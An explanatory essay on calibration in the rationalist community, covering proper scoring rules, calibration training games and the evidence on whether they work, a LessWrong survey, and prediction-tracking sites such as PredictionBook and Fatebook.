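# Calibration as a norm among rationalists: training games, prediction records and what they show

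## What calibration is and why LessWrong made it a norm

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. Psychologists were running exercises to train this skill by 1980. Since the late 2000s, an online community, mostly amateurs at forecasting, has treated calibration as a standard that any careful thinker should try to meet.

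That community formed around LessWrong, a forum about how to reason better, which the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in early 2009. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, the site began with Yudkowsky's older blog posts, arranged into "sequences" to be read in order. Many of its readers also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

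### Credence, calibration and resolution

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a statement, a measure of how strongly they believe it. The mathematician Andrew Critch explains credence through a choice between bets in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of LessWrong and runs workshops on reasoning). Roughly, you are at least 90% sure that Joe is at the party if you would rather bet on him being there than on a roulette wheel where 89% of the slots win.

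Suppose a woman judged each of 20 statements 80% likely to be true. If she is well calibrated, about 16 of them should prove true. Only 14 did, a hit rate of 70%, so she appears overconfident; 19 would have suggested underconfidence. A gap of two in 20 could easily be luck, so people who take calibration seriously collect many predictions. Her calibration curve plots her hit rate against the probability she assigned, using her statements at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal, but her point at 80% falls below it because her hit rate there was 70%.

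Most people without training are overconfident. Luke Muehlhauser, who was in charge of improving forecasts at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that statements people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes a test that asked 200 people which of two American cities was larger (Denver or Phoenix, say). They were 75% confident on average and got 45% right. Guessing would have got 50%, so the questions must have been misleading, and Dorst argues that such results are harder to interpret than they look.

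Being calibrated is different from being right often. LessWrong's definition uses the example of two people. Person A gets 60% of two-way choices right and is exactly 60% confident each time, while Person B is right 90% of the time but claims 99% confidence. A is better calibrated, even though B knows more. A well-known way to cheat is to answer every true-or-false question by flipping a coin and always say you are 50% sure. In the long run you will be right half the time, so your calibration will be perfect, but your answers will give no information. The coin-flipper lacks resolution, the ability to separate what is true from what is false, which Yudkowsky calls "discrimination".

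### Scoring rules and honest probabilities

A good scoring rule therefore has to reward both qualities and give people no reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Many natural-looking rules fail the second requirement. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* shows why with a light that flashes red half the time, blue 30% of the time and green 20% of the time. Before each flash, you divide a dollar of play money among the colours, and you then receive in real money the amount you put on the colour that came up.

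If you bet 40 cents on blue, 50 on green and 10 on red, your average winnings are 0.30 × 40 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.50 × 10, or 27 cents a round. Betting the true frequencies (30 cents on blue, 20 on green and 50 on red) raises the average to 38 cents, and betting the whole dollar on red raises it to 50. A player who believes red has a 50% chance therefore does best by betting as if red were certain, and an experimenter reading the bets would learn only which colour the player favoured.

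A proper scoring rule is one under which you get the best expected score by reporting your real credence. One such rule charges you for the square of your error. Take a light with just two colours, and let *p* be your bet on the first colour and *f* the frequency with which it flashes. You get 1 − (1 − *p*)² when that colour wins and 1 − *p*² when the other does. Work out the average and it comes to

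1 − *f*(1 − *f*) − (*p* − *f*)²

You control only the last term, which penalizes the gap between the probability you state and the true value. The penalty is zero when *p* equals *f*, and you lose money if you state a number that is too high or too low.

Yudkowsky prefers a different proper rule, under which your score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. He prefers it because your total is the same whether the experimenter scores two flashes separately or as a pair. If you give green 60% on the first flash and then give blue 25% on the second, you have given the pair "green, then blue" a probability of 15%, and the logarithms of 0.60 and 0.25 sum to the logarithm of 0.15. The rule also heavily penalizes false certainty, because the score falls without limit as the probability you gave to the truth approaches zero.

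Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to show how such a rule trades calibration against resolution. Someone who says 50% every time gives the actual string of answers a probability of one in 1,024, or about 0.001. A second person claims 90% confidence in each answer and gets eight right. This person is overconfident, but the probability they gave the actual string is 0.9 to the eighth power times 0.1 squared, or about 0.004, roughly four times that of the first person, who was perfectly calibrated. Had the second person said 80%, the figure would have been nearly 0.007. Knowing something about the questions therefore improved the score more than good calibration did.

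Calibration is also easier to acquire than accuracy. If someone habitually says "a million to one" and is right nine times in ten, you can repair their calibration by replacing the phrase with "nine to one", but changing the phrase won't make them right 95 times in 100. Yudkowsky takes this as a reply to anyone who thinks rationality means being modest, and he calls saying 50% to everything "the cheater's way out".

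### Yudkowsky's case for the norm

According to Yudkowsky, someone who claims to be "98% certain" that canola oil has more omega-3 than olive oil is reporting a feeling, something like a progress bar that is nearly full. He wants the number to be a testable claim that you could answer a hundred similar questions of equal difficulty and be wrong about twice.

Taken literally, calibration is a severe demand. In *Infinite Certainty*, an essay in the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a hundred people who each make ten statements they are 99% sure of. If they were well calibrated, about ten of the thousand statements would be wrong. Yudkowsky reports that experiments on calibration have found more errors than that, but he declines to describe them because he had noticed that people who heard about them used them to dismiss the confidence of anyone they disagreed with and forgot them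 when judging their own.

Higher confidence levels quickly become absurd. A person who is 99.99% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 is claiming to be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and get only about one wrong. Yudkowsky allows that this might be possible for something so simple, but doubts it for "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999%, the claim covers a million statements, which would take most of a year to make at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. Few people who think through what such a percentage implies will want to claim it.

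Good calibration means avoiding underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In *The Sin of Underconfidence*, Yudkowsky ranks underconfidence third among the "besetting sins" of rationalists and blames it partly on their reading. Someone who has learned about dozens of biases, but doesn't know how badly they suffer from each, will correct a little, then a little more, and may end up worse off than if they hadn't corrected. Modesty also looks nicer than pride, so nobody complains. A proper scoring rule still penalizes underconfidence. If you say 98% a thousand times and are wrong only five times, you lose points because you should have said 99.5%.

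Outside a scoring game, underconfidence does harm by keeping people from trying things. By this point the essay is about confidence in one's own abilities as well as in statements, which is a wider subject than calibration. Yudkowsky's remedy is to test yourself instead of talking yourself into more or less confidence. As a child preparing for a maths exam, he found his practice scores falling, looked over the answer sheets, and saw that he had been pencilling in correct answers and then erasing them. He decided to trust his instincts, and the scores went back up. He had learned from his marks, not from introspection, that he was doubting himself too much.

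Even so, calibration is not one of the virtues listed in the nearest thing the movement has to a creed, Yudkowsky's 2006 essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality". The twelve are curiosity, relinquishment, lightness, evenness, argument, empiricism, simplicity, humility, perfectionism, precision, scholarship and a nameless twelfth, "the void". Precision comes closest to calibration, since it includes letting each piece of evidence move your beliefs by exactly the right amount. But Yudkowsky's example of precision illustrates resolution. If a quantity turns out to be 42, "between 40 and 50" was a more useful answer than "between 1 and 100", though both were correct. Humility comes next. The essay treats merely confessing that you are fallible as boasting, and says humility means taking specific steps in anticipation of your own errors, which would seem to include keeping a record of how often you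 are wrong.

### A kind of honesty

The essays mostly recommend calibration for the thinker's own sake, but Critch adds that it also matters to other people. If you are well calibrated, you can tell others accurately how far to trust you, whereas acting as though you know something you don't misleads them, even if you don't mean to. Critch writes that calibration "can even be seen as a kind of honesty". Critch allows that people sometimes want to project more confidence than they have, but says they should at least be able to admit their true level of confidence to themselves.

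How much calibration helps depends on the listener. Yudkowsky points out that someone who knows your record can read your "90%" as 80% and lose very little. Most listeners don't know your record, so they can't make that correction.

Duncan Sabien took the argument much further in *Overconfidence is Deceit*, an essay on LessWrong. Sabien argues that false beliefs harm the people who hold them, and that a confident manner persuades people whether or not the speaker is right. Overconfident speakers therefore predictably damage other people's beliefs, and Sabien concludes that we should judge overconfidence, careless or deliberate, much as we judge deceit. Sabien uses a few examples from politics to support the claim that overconfidence benefits the speaker, but says this claim needs better evidence.

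Several commenters objected. One noted that when everyone exaggerates and everyone discounts for it, a person who suddenly speaks plainly will mislead too. The same commenter had been attacked for overconfidence early in the Covid pandemic over claims that turned out to be correct, and feared that readers would start attacking confidence itself. Another wanted to put most of the burden on listeners, because people who come up with new ideas need room to be wrong. A third complained that scoring rules give nobody a reason to work on the important questions. These objections are reasons not to police other people's tone, but they mostly don't apply to Critch's version, which asks only that any probability you state match how often such claims turn out to be true.

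### Events that happen only once

Some people deny that a probability can mean anything for an event that happens only once. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, you can check a 40% chance of drawing white by drawing repeatedly. But the 2012 election happened once, and Obama either won or he didn't, so they don't see what fact a 70% chance of his winning could describe.

Critch concedes that there was no objectively correct probability to assign to that election, and that a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of a series of credences. But the 70% still has a meaning, because it describes which bets you would take. You would be indifferent between betting on Obama and betting on a wheel that wins 70% of the time.

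Critch suggests that a good record on past events should lend weight to your next forecast, even on an unrelated subject, because the same person is making it. The inner cues that people consult when they decide how sure they are, such as nervousness or ease, recur across subjects. For example, when you say 70%, you might be right 80% of the time if you feel nervous and 40% of the time if you feel relaxed. Knowing this would be useful whatever the subject. Critch presents the idea as a psychological hypothesis and invites social scientists to test it.

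Scott Alexander, a blogger who joined LessWrong in its early days, returned to the dispute in 2024 in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first argues that words are too imprecise. Everyone accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely", but that could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act differently in each case. He also rejects the idea that people who give a number are claiming knowledge they lack. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and as far as you can tell, so does a coin you know is biased in an unknown direction. The figure describes the balance between outcomes, and you can ask separately how much study went into it.

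Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions. Suppose they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who used random ones. If critics still won't call that a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in the same way.

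There is good evidence that the precision is real. In *Value of Precision*, Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and colleagues took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and rounded the numbers to match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts, and accuracy fell consistently. But those forecasts, like most of Samotsvety's, were on questions that were later answered. Alexander wants to extend the practice to questions such as whether AI will destroy humanity this century, where no comparable record exists. He grants that people should hold such numbers more lightly, but maintains that a number is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion. That seems right as a point about communication, but it gives a listener much less reason to act on the number than Samotsvety's record does.

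In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky himself advised against turning a gut feeling into a figure and then calculating with it in most cases. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He allowed that putting a feeling into numbers can expose an inconsistency, but warned that an event your gut rates at "one in a thousand" will not actually happen one time in a thousand.

Yudkowsky was provoked by an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes had given at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the papers proving the machine safe contained an error, and at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the machine would destroy the world if they did. Yudkowsky thought the worry was legitimate but the arithmetic was bogus. He said it would be better to debate the general rule of banning physics experiments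 whenever the safety argument might be mistaken.

He acknowledges a difficulty in his position. By the test in *Infinite Certainty*, he could not make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Yet a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him far more than the collider did. He has no solution and does not pretend to have one. Critch's project trains people to make exactly this conversion of feelings into numbers, but it fits with the essay better than it first appears to, because it works with credences between 50% and 99%. A few dozen predictions give some idea of whether events you call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, while checking your "one in a thousand" would take thousands.

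### From essays to tools

The idea took about ten years to spread from blog posts to a funder. Overcoming Bias, the blog Yudkowsky wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, began in November 2006, and his posts moved to LessWrong in February 2009, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*. Later that year, LessWrong readers were trying PredictionBook, a website for logging predictions. In spring 2012, Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia built the Credence Calibration Game for CFAR, whose name became public that May, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

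In July 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years for general support, not for calibration in particular. That October, Muehlhauser, who had practised on an online calibration game, explained that the funder cared about calibration because its grants rested on subjective judgments, such as a 20% chance that a certain campaign would succeed. The funder was having a more extensive training game built for its staff, and later opened the game to the public. *Fatebook*, a more recent site announced on the EA Forum, lets anyone record a prediction, sends an email when it is due to be judged, and draws the calibration curve.

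## Practising on questions with known answers

You can practise calibration on any question whose answer you don't know but can look up. Quiz questions work well because you can answer a hundred in an evening and mark each one straight away, whereas you may have to wait a year to find out whether a prediction about an election was right.

### A round of the Credence Calibration Game

Each question in CFAR's Credence Calibration Game has two possible answers. For example, you might have to choose the richer of two people from a list of the world's ten richest in 2011. You pick an answer, state your credence in it (50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%) and see your points immediately. At 80%, you gain 68 points if you are right and lose 132 if you are wrong.

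The points come from the logarithmic rule that Yudkowsky favours, shifted so that a pure guess scores zero. If *p* is the probability you gave to the true answer, your score is

100 × log₂(2*p*)

Here *p* is the probability you assigned to the right answer. If you put 80% on one option, *p* is 0.8 when that option is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, and a *p* of 0.2 produces the 132-point loss. Critch interprets the score as information, in hundredths of a bit. It measures how much your answer would have helped a listener who thought both options equally likely.

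| Credence stated | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | +26 | +49 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average for a player who is right 70% of the time | 0 | +9 | +12 | +8 | −10 | −100 |

A player who is right 70% of the time averages 12 points a question by saying 70% (0.7 × 49 − 0.3 × 74). If the same player says 90%, they lose an average of 10 points a question, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

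Small errors lower the score very little, though. If the same player says 80%, the average falls by only four points, while a right and a wrong answer differ by 200. The player would need many hundreds of questions to notice the loss from the score alone. Players probably learn more from the game's other feedback, which shows whether they are over- or underconfident at each credence.

Critch considered simpler rules. If a right answer at 80% earned 30 points and a wrong one lost 30, with other credences scored in proportion, players would do best to exaggerate, as in Yudkowsky's game with the coloured light. Doubling the losses doesn't fix this. Critch describes the best strategy under that rule as very slightly dishonest, but it is more dishonest than that, because players do best to say 99% whenever they are more than two-thirds sure and 50% otherwise. Critch thought the squared-error rule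 too lenient towards someone who says 99.999% and is wrong.

The designers generated the questions from lists so that players wouldn't try to guess whether a question was a trick. They also avoided true-or-false questions because most random statements about the world are false, and a quiz in which half of them are true might teach people to believe too much. They deliberately included some hard topics. Many players feel they have "no idea" about sport and want to say 50% every time, but Critch says that knowing some history or geography can sometimes get them to 60% or 70%.

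CFAR has used the game in its workshops, and the physicist Saul Perlmutter and two colleagues used it in a university course called "Sense, Sensibility, and Science". Critch still calls it "a very crude implementation" of the idea.

### Calibrate Your Judgment

In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser drew on a webinar he had attended to argue for a bigger calibration game. Two of the other participants, who seemed new to calibration, were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions but perfectly calibrated by the last. He found this "somewhat inspiring", because few skills that useful improve so much in a few hours.

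The company behind the webinar, Hubbard Decision Research, had trained more than 1,000 people since 2001. Doug Hubbard reported that 80% of them reached perfect calibration on trivia within hours, and that the training predicted success at real forecasts, though this evidence came largely from his own company's data. Muehlhauser also cited Royal Dutch Shell, which had its geologists estimate the chance of oil at past sites before showing them what the drillers found. The geologists are reportedly now well calibrated about new sites. Muehlhauser expected training to help mainly with calibration, and thought resolution would come from knowing the subject.

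Open Philanthropy commissioned the app, Calibrate Your Judgment, from Clearer Thinking, a website with free tools for better reasoning. Muir (2019), writing on that site, says the app has thousands of questions, enough for many hours of practice. Open Philanthropy expected many users to find it the most useful free training of its kind online, but admitted that a developer with more time could make something better. It later removed hundreds of badly worded questions after users complained.

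The questions cover trivia, simple maths, politics and judging correlations from scatter plots. For some, you choose or enter an answer and say how likely it is to be right. For the others, you give a range that should have a stated probability of containing the correct number, such as a date.

Greenberg, the app's lead developer, explains its scoring in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018). He admires the logarithmic score but thinks its standard form would discourage learners. The best possible result is zero, so even an excellent answer earns no points. A beginner who is certain and wrong loses infinitely many points, and one who is very confident and wrong can lose more than they will ever win back. Greenberg speculates that a few such losses would make people afraid to express high confidence. The usual squared-error rule avoids such large losses, but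 it can award points to someone who gave the right answer only a 30% chance, which users found confusing.

Greenberg's "Practical" rule adjusts the logarithmic score so that right answers gain points, wrong answers lose them and a blind guess gets zero. Let *c* be your stated confidence in your answer and *g* the chance of getting it right by guessing. With the app's settings, which cap confidence at 99% and the reward at 10 points, you receive

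10 × log(*c* / *g*) ÷ log(0.99 / *g*) if you are right

10 × log((1 − *c*) / (1 − *g*)) ÷ log(0.99 / *g*) if you are wrong

On a question with four options, someone who is 50% sure of their choice gains about 5 points if right and loses about 3 if wrong. The rule is still proper because the adjustment only multiplies the score by a constant and subtracts amounts that don't depend on the stated confidence. The one exception is at the limits, where someone who is 99.9% sure has to say 99%.

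With two options, the Practical rule is the Credence Calibration Game's rule with the points divided by about ten. A wrong answer at 99% loses 57 points, while the most you can gain is 10. That is the same ratio as in Critch's table, so a learner who might be scared off by the older game has nearly as much reason to avoid this one.

The app uses proper scoring rules for everything except ranges. A standard proper rule for 90% ranges of dates might deduct one point for each year of width and 20 for each year by which the range misses the truth. Greenberg objects that you can lose points even when the range contains the answer, and that you lose the most by admitting ignorance with a very wide range. The rule also gives no extra reward for centring the range on the truth.

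The app's "Distance" rule fixes these complaints. If your range runs from *L* to *U* and contains the true value *x*, you get

40 × (*x* − *L*)(*U* − *x*) / (*U* − *L*)² × 1 / (1 + (*U* − *L*) / 100)

The score is close to 10 when a narrow range is centred on the truth, and falls to zero at the edges. The app widens your range slightly before scoring, so an answer exactly on the edge you gave still earns something. If the answer falls outside the range, you lose more points the further away it is, up to 57. For quantities you might misjudge by a factor of a hundred, such as the number of stars in the galaxy, an "Order of Magnitude" rule applies the same scoring to ratios instead of differences.

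Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper and says the gain in usability is worth it, but the drawback isn't trivial. Suppose you know that something happened in a particular decade but have no idea when. An honest 90% range would be nine years wide, and under the Distance rule it would score about 6 points on average. A 20-year range centred on the same decade would score about 7.6. A player who chases points will therefore learn to be underconfident, giving ranges that are too wide. Since most people's ranges start out too narrow, this might look like progress for a while.

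### Does the practice carry over?

Being well calibrated about the wealth of billionaires in 2011 has little use in itself. The games are worth playing only if Critch's hypothesis about inner cues is right and practice on trivia improves your judgment on other questions.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) offers the most direct support. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training on the more challenging version of an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. The students had not trained on football, so some benefit of the training seems to have carried over to a new subject.

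The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad categories by background and then compares people in the same category who had different training. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how hard a student tries. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports less encouraging results from Hubbard's own course. The study tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the course, which takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with feedback. The two main techniques taught are to compare a bet on your answer with a bet on a wheel, much as Critch does, and to assume you are wrong and explain why.

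Each test had 20 two-choice questions, such as whether greater New York had more people than Tokyo, and 20 questions asking for a range that had a 90% chance of containing a city's population. The analysts were badly overconfident about the ranges, which contained the right figure only about 56% of the time, averaged over both tests. After the course they did much better, by about one standard deviation.

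On the two-choice questions, though, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% before the course to 76% after, a difference that could be chance, but their confidence fell further. Analysts' improvement on one kind of question had almost no correlation with their improvement on the other, even though both kinds were about city populations.

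Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had learned to be less confident, but had not become better at telling when they were likely to be right. The course encouraged this by telling trainees that they would probably be overconfident, advising them to start with extremely wide ranges, and having them look for reasons they might be wrong but not for reasons they might be right. If the researchers had tested only ranges, the course would have looked very successful. The improvement in Muehlhauser's webinar may have the same explanation, since two grossly overconfident people would improve just as quickly if they learned only to lower their numbers.

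The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice. Half the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

Martin and Mandel (2025) ran the two largest experiments, with 610 and 871 participants and a control group in each, and reported them in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned only whether each answer was right and what percentage they got right in each block of questions. Another group also saw their score under Greenberg's Practical rule and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated.

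People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated overall but didn't improve more than anyone else. The participants practised on the same kind of question throughout, so they didn't even have to carry a skill from one subject to another. This result is therefore a problem for feedback games in general, as well as for Critch's hypothesis.

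A general fall in confidence would explain both the football result and the analysts' results. It would help overconfident students and improve ranges that were too narrow, but hurt analysts who were already underconfident. It doesn't explain why feedback had no effect in the city experiments. Perhaps people don't change their habits after seeing only their scores, and need someone to tell them how to correct their errors, as Hubbard's course does. But the football students improved without an instructor or teaching materials, so either the harder training helped or the modest gain came from differences between the groups that matching missed.

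A better experiment would randomly assign people to training, then test them on a new subject with both easy and hard questions. People who had learned to judge how sure they were should become more confident on the easy questions if they had been underconfident there, and less confident on the hard ones if they had been overconfident. People who had only learned to give lower numbers would give them on both kinds of question. Kelly and Mandel suggest something similar, varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test.

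So far, there is better evidence for practising on the judgments you need to make than for practising on trivia. In their review of earlier work, Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are very well calibrated, and all find out quickly whether they were right. Shell's geologists also trained on judgments from their own work, using oil sites. Earlier studies also found that calibration does not carry over easily from one kind of task to another.

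Critch's game has had some success with language models. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models a record of their own play cut their average calibration error on other questions from 0.311 to 0.279, but asking them to reason step by step cut it more, to 0.166.

### How well calibrated were LessWrong's readers?

LessWrong's 2014 survey suggests that reading about calibration isn't enough to make people good at it, even among the site's long-standing members. The survey, which drew 1,503 responses, included ten general-knowledge questions and asked people how likely each of their answers was to be right. *2014 Survey Results* describes the outcome as "horrendous". Respondents were underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. Only 44% of those who were 100% sure they knew the best-selling computer game (Minecraft) were right, as were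 13% of those who were 50% sure.

Calibration scores had no relation to IQ, to karma (the points members earn when others vote for their posts) or to other signs of involvement in the community. "Veterans of the site do no better than newbies on this measure," the write-up concludes. Readers were to blame for neglecting the basics, according to the write-up, because a little training could make anyone well calibrated very quickly. The later experiments suggest that this claim about training was too optimistic.

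The verdict on the readers was probably too harsh as well. Even well-calibrated people will look overconfident on a question that is harder than it seemed, and underconfident on one that is easier. A commenter under the results instead added up each person's ten probabilities and compared the total with the number they got right. The 1,141 people in this analysis expected 4.79 correct answers on average and got 4.40, an overconfidence of about four percentage points, which the commenter thought was small by the standards of published research. This doesn't prove good calibration either, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

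By this measure the veterans did better. The gap was 0.39 questions for the whole group, but 0.14 for members with at least 1,000 karma and 0.15 for the 91 people who had attended a CFAR workshop. With only ten questions, a single one can change the result. Without the question about the computer game, the high-karma members were almost exactly as accurate as they expected. The gap was also 0.15 among people with high test scores, whether or not they had been to a workshop, so CFAR may have attracted people who would have done well anyway.

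## Recording predictions about the world and one's own life

If people become calibrated mainly on the kinds of judgment they practise, someone who wants to be right about work, friends or the news should practise on those. They write down a prediction with a credence and later mark it true or false. Unlike in a quiz, they have to write the questions themselves, which is often the hardest part.

### Wording a prediction

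A good first prediction is about something that matters to the person making it and will have an answer within days or weeks. It is worded so that a stranger could judge it, and it includes a date for doing so. It helps to write down a credence before looking at anyone else's, because other people's numbers will pull it towards them. On the chosen date, the person judges the prediction as it was written, even if they meant something else.

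Suppose the head of a small team believes that the company's new website "is going well", which hardly anything could prove false. She asks herself what she would do differently if it were going badly, and realizes she would postpone the advertising she is about to book. So she writes, "By 5 p.m. on Friday 26 June, someone outside the company will have paid for an order through the new site." The team met two of its last five deadlines, which suggests 40%, but most of the work is done, so she writes down 55%. She can already see from this that booking the advertising now would be a gamble at close to even odds.

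On the Friday, the site is finished and looks good, but the bank hasn't approved the payment system and nobody has bought anything. The prediction was false, though she will be tempted to call it nearly true or to blame the bank. The adverts would have sent customers to a shop that couldn't take their money.

According to the LessWrong essay *Fluent cruxy predictions*, the most important skill to train is turning the question your decision depends on into one you can check. In *Prediction Markets*, a long page on betting and forecasting, Gwern suggests testing a prediction's wording by imagining that the judge is a version of you who was raised in a household with the opposite politics and is as suspicious of your motives as you are of theirs. "The globe will warm by 1°F" fails this test because it doesn't specify by when, who measures the warming, or whether 0.9°F counts. Gwern's improved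 version refers to the average in the next report of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

Gwern found that most of their own beliefs couldn't be tested, and that pundits' claims were no easier to test. In 2011, for example, commentators argued furiously about whether the United States would lose its top credit rating, but rarely said whether they meant from one rating agency, most or all.

Doubt about the judge can matter even when nobody doubts the facts. After Tripoli fell in August 2011, everyone trading on the betting site Intrade agreed that Muammar Gaddafi's government was finished. Yet they gave only about a 67% chance to a contract that he would no longer be Libya's leader at the end of the month, because they weren't sure Intrade would judge it sensibly. (It did.)

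### Arriving at a number

Gwern joined PredictionBook in July 2010, became its main user, and described the experience in "1001 PredictionBook Nights". Gwern advises starting with a base rate, which is how often the same sort of thing has happened before. For example, Fukushima and Chernobyl were the only nuclear disasters of their size in more than 40 years, or about one every 20 years. Another by the end of 2020 sounded likely just after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but Gwern put the starting figure for those nine years at about 40%. You can then adjust that figure for better safety rules or ageing plants.

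Gwern also asks what must already be true for a prediction to come true. In November 2011, Gwern gave a 3% chance that someone would have lived to 130 by 2025. Such a person would already have been 116, and the oldest person then alive was 115, so the prediction could not come true.

Another check is to split a predicted scenario into its steps. One PredictionBook user gave 80% to a scenario in which Barack Obama won re-election, Hillary Clinton brokered a two-state peace between Israel and Palestine, and this won her the presidency in 2016. Gwern counts six events in it, including her decision to run and her nomination. Even if each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be only about 26%. You can overdo this, since any scenario looks improbable if you divide it into enough steps.

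Listing the ways something could happen has the opposite effect. Someone who gives 15% to an Israeli air strike on Iran, 5% to covert operations and 15% to an American strike has given an attack a 35% chance, perhaps without noticing. Gwern suggests estimating the chance of no attack first, then dividing what is left among the kinds of attack.

Your record may later show that you chose some probabilities out of habit. In *Takeaways from calibration training*, the LessWrong user Olli reports making about 100 predictions about everyday events and being well calibrated except at two-thirds, where only three events out of ten happened. Olli realized that "two-thirds" was what came to mind when there was no good way to think about a question. A well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 2% of the time, though checking several credences makes it more likely that at least one will look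 this bad by chance.

### PredictionBook and the will to continue

*Track your calibration* (Yudkowsky, 2009) announced PredictionBook on 14 October 2009. Tricycle Developments, the company that hosted LessWrong, had built it. Yudkowsky expected that users would struggle to think of good short-term predictions and to carry on when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". He hoped that rationalists would keep each other going by challenging one another to record their disagreements. Yudkowsky had just been too pessimistic about attendance at a conference, which Michael Vassar had predicted correctly, and he planned to record their next disagreement.

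Most people who tried PredictionBook didn't keep using it. Of the 1,846 who made forecasts there, 63% made fewer than five, while 76 made about two-thirds of all the forecasts. The site was slow, and early users found the buttons so confusing that some marked other people's predictions "right" when they only meant to add a probability.

Gwern kept recording predictions and found it a lot of work. Some predictions took seconds, but others took considerable research, and Gwern had to write most of them. Gwern also copied in predictions from elsewhere, including WrongTomorrow, a site for checking pundits. Its moderators fell behind with the judging, and its owner eventually shut down the server. When Gwern had entered more than 1,600 predictions, only about 380 had been judged.

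Gwern says that recording predictions brought self-knowledge. Early on, Gwern seemed overconfident at 95% and above but underconfident between 60% and 90%. Gwern was also too optimistic, especially about people Gwern liked. A five-year prediction about a fellow LessWrong member who was trying to sort out his life proved false within a month. Gwern already knew about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but kept committing it until the predictions were on record. Written predictions also made it harder to claim to have known something all along. Gwern had given one agency's 2011 downgrade of American debt only a 5% chance, and saw pundits claim afterwards that the agencies had never been trustworthy.

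These are one person's impressions, and Gwern labels them subjective. Gwern noticed no help with keeping resolutions, though without having tracked this carefully.

### Fatebook

Adam Binksmith launched Fatebook, a website for recording predictions, on 11 July 2023 at Sage, a charity that builds forecasting tools. It was designed to remove the small annoyances that make people give up recording predictions. You open the site, type a prediction, press tab, type a probability and press return. A browser extension, released in February 2024, lets you do this on other web pages and put the forecast into a document. Teams can also use Fatebook inside Slack and Discord.

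Predictions are private unless you share them. The developers could read them in the database, but promise not to. If you share a question, you can hide other people's forecasts until you have made your own. A PredictionBook user had asked for the same feature because everyone else's estimates were visible and hard to ignore.

Some users are enthusiastic. One called Fatebook a "game changer" for using predictions in decisions and donated $1,000. Prediction records can also show poor calibration. Beeminder, a service that charges people money when they fall behind on their goals, published the calibration curve of team member Oliver Mayor. Things he called 90% likely happened 55% of the time.

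In *Notice of related project*, posted the day after Fatebook's launch, Binksmith (as adam-binks, 2023) invited PredictionBook's users to try the new site and bring their old predictions. The head of the team maintaining PredictionBook replied that few of its developers could still keep the software up to date, and encouraged people to move. He hoped to make the old site read-only. Bellroy's *PredictionBook* page, which holds the site's code, has been frozen since 10 January 2024.

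Anyone starting a record in 2026 would therefore do better with Fatebook, which Sage's fundraising page, *Sage Future*, includes among its projects. Sage has received $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its funding request on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors. The request lists a lack of user growth as a likely cause of failure.

### Public or private?

A public record is harder to tamper with than a private one, where nobody will notice if you delete an embarrassing prediction. Gwern once predicted that moderators of a Bitcoin forum would delete a discussion of the Silk Road, an online drug market. When they did, the dated prediction was better evidence of censorship than a complaint made afterwards would have been. Other people can also object if you score your own predictions too generously, and a rival's forecast gives you a reason to come back and check who was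 right.

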